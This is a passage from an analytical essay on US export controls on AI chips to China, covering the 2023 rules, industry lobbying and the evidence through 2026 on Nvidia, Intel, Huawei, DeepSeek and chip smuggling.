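Officials are more likely to have dropped the limit on cloud computing that they were reportedly considering in June. The October 2023 rules stopped Chinese firms from buying controlled chips for their own foreign data centres, but the firms could still rent time on them from American or other foreign cloud companies. BIS said it was concerned about this and asked for public comments on what to do. Again, chip executives need not have been responsible. Renting out computing time had never clearly counted as an export, and cloud providers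 had the most to lose from a limit.

There is no sign that the lobbying narrowed the controls on the chips themselves. BIS adopted the tighter limit on computing speed that had already seemed close on 17 July, extending the controls to data-centre chips with a TPP as low as 1,600. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi had asked for a lower limit on link speed. BIS instead removed the link-speed test, which was at least as strict for the A800 as lowering the limit. BIS reached much the same conclusion as the executives about how well Chinese customers were coping with the slower chips, but treated it as a reason to ban those chips.

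### What industry did get

The rule itself is better evidence of which kinds of request worked. In it, BIS answered 43 public comments it had collected on the October 2022 rule, months before the July meetings. BIS did not name the commenters, so it is unclear which requests came from Nvidia, Intel or Qualcomm. But several comments made the same arguments the chief executives later made in person.

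BIS accommodated comments about clarity or the cost of compliance. Commenters complained that the old measure of speed relied on the word "operations", which has no consistent meaning in the industry, so BIS wrote the TPP formula. Others objected to a catch-all clause covering products in any category that met the thresholds, and BIS replaced it with a list of nine categories. It also clarified that the limits on Americans working with Chinese chip factories did not cover clerical tasks or published research.

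It was much less accommodating when a request would have weakened the controls:

- One commenter argued that companies' own compliance programmes reduced the need for further controls. BIS replied that such programmes only follow the rules as written.
- Another wanted to exempt computers that contained a single controlled chip. BIS refused, because exporters could then have used computers to get the chips to China.
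- A third wanted to narrow the rules that extend US controls to foreign-made products, warning that manufacturers would otherwise design American technology out. BIS refused this too.

Gelsinger's main arguments were already among the comments. One commenter wrote that companies reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, and another that China might retaliate. BIS agreed that trade with China was important and said it took such concerns into account, but that these concerns "cannot deter BIS" from protecting national security. When a commenter warned that the controls were helping Chinese suppliers, BIS replied that it knew this might happen, would monitor it and wanted more information. The warning was close to Huang's argument, and BIS clearly did not think it a reason to hold back.

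The SIA had requested an impact assessment in July. The closest the rule came to this was a promise to invite public comments for the next annual report to Congress, which must describe how export controls affect American technological leadership. BIS agreed that consulting companies before issuing a rule is useful, but said it sometimes had to act faster.

BIS wrote that it had "engaged extensively" with its technical advisory committees, on which industry experts sit, to revise the measures for AI chips. A company that wanted to influence an exact definition could probably do more through these committees than in a meeting with the secretary of state. The committees' work may also help explain why the final rule was so careful about gaming chips.

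### The response

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) reacted more mildly than in its July statement and no longer asked for a pause. In its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023), issued on the morning of the announcement, it said it was evaluating the impact and recognised the need to protect national security. It warned that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could drive foreign customers to other suppliers, and asked for closer coordination with allies, according to WorldECR's *Semiconductor lobby warns against ‘overly broad’ US export controls*. Nine days later it wrote to Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, to ask for 90 days instead of 60 to comment on the rules, Ma (2023) reported in *US export controls unsettle semiconductor industry* for the state-run China Daily.

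On 2 December, Raimondo told a defence conference in California that some chip company chief executives had been "a little cranky" with her over the lost revenue. "Such is life," she said, according to Martin, adding that national security mattered more than short-term revenue. She also asked Congress for more money for BIS, comparing its $200 million budget to the cost of a few fighter jets.

She then singled out Nvidia. If a company redesigned a chip to fall just below a limit and the chip still let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The H20 fit that description, but the government did not restrict it until April 2025.

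## Have the executives' warnings been borne out?

The executives' warnings have been borne out only in part. By December 2026 there was little sign that the United States had lost factories or research because of the controls, and Nvidia had grown enormously. Huang's warning about Chinese alternatives has proved more accurate, though Beijing's own policy explains much of the change. The claim that controls did not slow Chinese AI was a fair description of the October 2022 rule, but it is a poor description of the later ones.

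### How the same case fared under Trump

Nvidia could still legally sell the H20 in China when Raimondo left office in January 2025. On 9 April the Trump administration told the company that it now needed a licence to do so. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplies it no longer needed, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

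According to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025), the block lasted about three months. Huang lobbied hard against it and met Trump at the White House in July. Within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences. Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", which was very close to Huang's argument in 2023. But officials also tied the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, so it is hard to say how much Huang influenced it.

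In December 2025 Trump offered to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January and still governs direct sales to China. BIS now considers applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s case by case. That TPP limit is more than four times the A800's, the chip the companies had tried to keep on sale in 2023.

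The written conditions are strict. The exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders, and it may ship at most half as many units of a chip to China as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. But BIS may have been less strict in practice. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

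Washington then tightened a different part of the rules with an interim final rule on renting chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had left this gap open in October 2023. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply data centres in any country that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, although the law firm Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

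### Fewer American factories?

Gelsinger had warned that without Chinese orders Intel would have much less need for its Ohio complex. Intel had planned to start production there in 2025, but in February 2025 it postponed the opening of the first plant to 2030 or 2031. That July Lip-Bu Tan, who had become chief executive after Gelsinger left, slowed construction again.

Intel did not blame export controls for either decision. In February it said it wanted to match production to demand and to spend responsibly. In July Tan told employees that the company had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand. Gelsinger had planned to fill new plants partly by making chips for other companies, but too few large customers had signed up.

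Intel's accounts also point away from China. Its total revenue fell from $63.1 billion in 2022 to $53.1 billion in 2024, while its revenue from China fell from $17.1 billion to $15.5 billion. China therefore accounted for only about a sixth of the decline, and its share of Intel's sales rose from 27 to 29 per cent. (Intel counts sales by billing address, so some of those chips ended up in other countries.)

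The clearest direct effect of a control on Intel was the loss of its Huawei licence in May 2024. Intel then said its revenue for the quarter would be within its forecast range of $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion, but below the midpoint. That implies a shortfall of less than $500 million from the midpoint, which would probably be too small to have much bearing on whether Intel builds a $20 billion complex.

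Gelsinger's warning that Intel would build less without the Chinese market has not been tested, because Intel never lost that market. If it had, it might well have built less. By 2025 the controls had not spread to most of Intel's ordinary business, yet the Ohio project had stalled anyway.

### Weaker American research?

The executives had also said that Chinese revenue paid for American research. Nvidia is a natural test of this claim because the controls hit its main business directly. The revenue figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, and the research figures from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*, a compilation of its filings. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January.

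| Fiscal year | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20.2% | $8.7 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19.2% | $12.9 billion |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9.1% | $18.5 billion |

The October 2023 rules applied only to the last few months of Nvidia's fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2025, the first full year under the rules, the company's revenue from China doubled. It did not fall until fiscal 2026, the year of the H20 block, and it was still well above the fiscal 2024 level. These figures are a rough guide to the trade in AI chips, because they cover all of Nvidia's products, including gaming chips, and assign each sale to the country where the customer has its headquarters.

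Nvidia's research spending more than doubled over the same period and has kept growing. The company's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) puts it at $6.3 billion for the three months to April 2026, up from $4.0 billion a year earlier.

The best reply on Nvidia's behalf is that it would have grown even faster with full access to China. In 2025 Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. If Nvidia had earned that much more in fiscal 2026 and spent the same share of revenue on research, its research budget would have been about $4 billion, or nearly a quarter, larger. But Nvidia was not short of money for research. In the quarter to October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about one and a half times its research spending for the whole of fiscal 2026.

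Few chip companies have had an AI boom to make up for lost sales, and the evidence on ordinary suppliers gives the executives' warnings more support. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The affected suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value, and their profitability and employment fell. The economists found no evidence that supply chains moved to the United States or to friendly countries. The suppliers' share prices later recovered, so the $130 billion overstates the lasting damage, but the falls in profitability and employment are stronger evidence of harm.

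The study covered controls on selected Chinese customers rather than on particular products, so it gives more support to the companies' fears about Inspur and Huawei than to Nvidia's case for the A800. It measured the cost to firms but not whether the United States fell behind in technology.

*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, estimates that lost Chinese revenue would reduce research. But it models a scenario in which American chipmakers lose access to China's commercial markets. Gelsinger assumed roughly the same thing, and events so far have not borne it out.

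### More popular Chinese chips?

Huang's argument that controls helped his competitors looks much stronger now than it did in 2023. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Nvidia told investors in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that export controls had harmed its competitive position and encouraged customers in China and elsewhere to look for alternatives. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026.

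But the timing complicates the argument. Chinese customers kept buying from Nvidia in huge quantities while the H20 was freely available, even though controls had been in place for more than two years by then and Chinese chips were on sale throughout. The sharp change came in 2025, when Washington blocked the H20 and Beijing began to discourage purchases.

Beijing played a large part in weakening Nvidia's business in China. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over supposed security risks in the H20, just after Washington had agreed to allow sales of the chip again. Nvidia says in its annual report that the Chinese government has encouraged customers to buy from Chinese rivals and discouraged them from using Nvidia's data-centre products, including those designed to comply with American rules.

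From January 2026, American policy was far looser than anything the executives had asked for in 2023, which makes Nvidia's H200 an approximate test of whether the controls had been the main obstacle to sales. If they had been, sales should have recovered quickly. But Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Washington was licensing more buyers by then, but both governments were still scrutinising the trade (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

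Beijing then let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number under its own licences. James reported that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to October, about 2 per cent of its revenue, and then stopped shipping them. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no such sales.

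The controls probably sped up China's move away from American chips, which Beijing was already funding, but nobody has managed to measure by how much. Huang could fairly argue that Beijing wanted independence because Washington kept threatening to cut off supply, and the H20 block can only have strengthened the case for it. But the policy is older than the controls on AI chips. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. Huawei launched its first Ascend AI processor for data centres in 2019, three years before the October 2022 rule.

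Besides demand, Chinese companies need the capacity to make the chips. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in a single quarter just before the block. At the commonly reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 each, that is more than 300,000 chips, though each of Huawei's best chips does more raw computing than an H20. Kessler had an interest in a low estimate, and Huawei has expanded since. In September 2025 it was reportedly planning to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026.

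American controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory have held that expansion back. So Huang was probably right that controls on AI chips would increase demand for Huawei's products, but the controls on tools and memory made it harder for Huawei to meet that demand.

### No effect on Chinese AI?

One executive told officials in July 2023 that the controls had failed to slow China's AI development. The strongest evidence for this came in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled the best American ones of a few months earlier. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about two months. The company put the cost at $5.6 million, based on an assumed rental price for the chips and excluding earlier research and experiments.

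DeepSeek's V3 model is good evidence that the October 2022 rule was weak, but it is no evidence that the October 2023 rules failed. Nvidia could lawfully ship the H800 until October 2023, and DeepSeek was still getting results from it more than a year later. A control on new sales takes time to have an effect when customers already own plenty of chips.

DeepSeek itself saw the later controls as a hindrance. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In late 2025 its engineers wrote that their newest model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because they had used less computing power to train it. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.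 Chinese developers have some incentive to blame shortages for falling behind, but they were also admitting weakness to customers and investors.

Chinese models have nevertheless stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at the start of 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by about seven months on average since 2023, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. This fits equally well with the view that the controls made little difference and the view that China would have caught up without them. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from the output of American models, which helps them stay close with fewer chips.

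Some of the computing power behind those models came from chips that the controls were meant to keep out. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

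Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire (2026) sets out its history in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that draws partly on New York Times reporting. A new Singapore company took over Megaspeed three weeks after BIS barred sales to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and very little money. It then signed up Alibaba as its main customer and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

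Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire thinks some may have come from Aivres, the American affiliate of the server maker Inspur. Suppliers could sell to Aivres without a licence because the controls did not cover Chinese-owned firms inside the United States.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew.

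Chinese developers could also use American chips by renting them abroad, which was largely legal until November 2026. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained that they were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Smuggling partly supports the executives' case, because a control does less to slow buyers who can evade it. But it also suggests that Chinese developers found legal chips inadequate, since they paid smugglers for better ones. How much smuggling helped those developers depends on the number of chips, which Huang did not give the senators. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The low figure would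 have mattered little to Chinese AI as a whole, but the high one would have rivalled Huawei's entire output.
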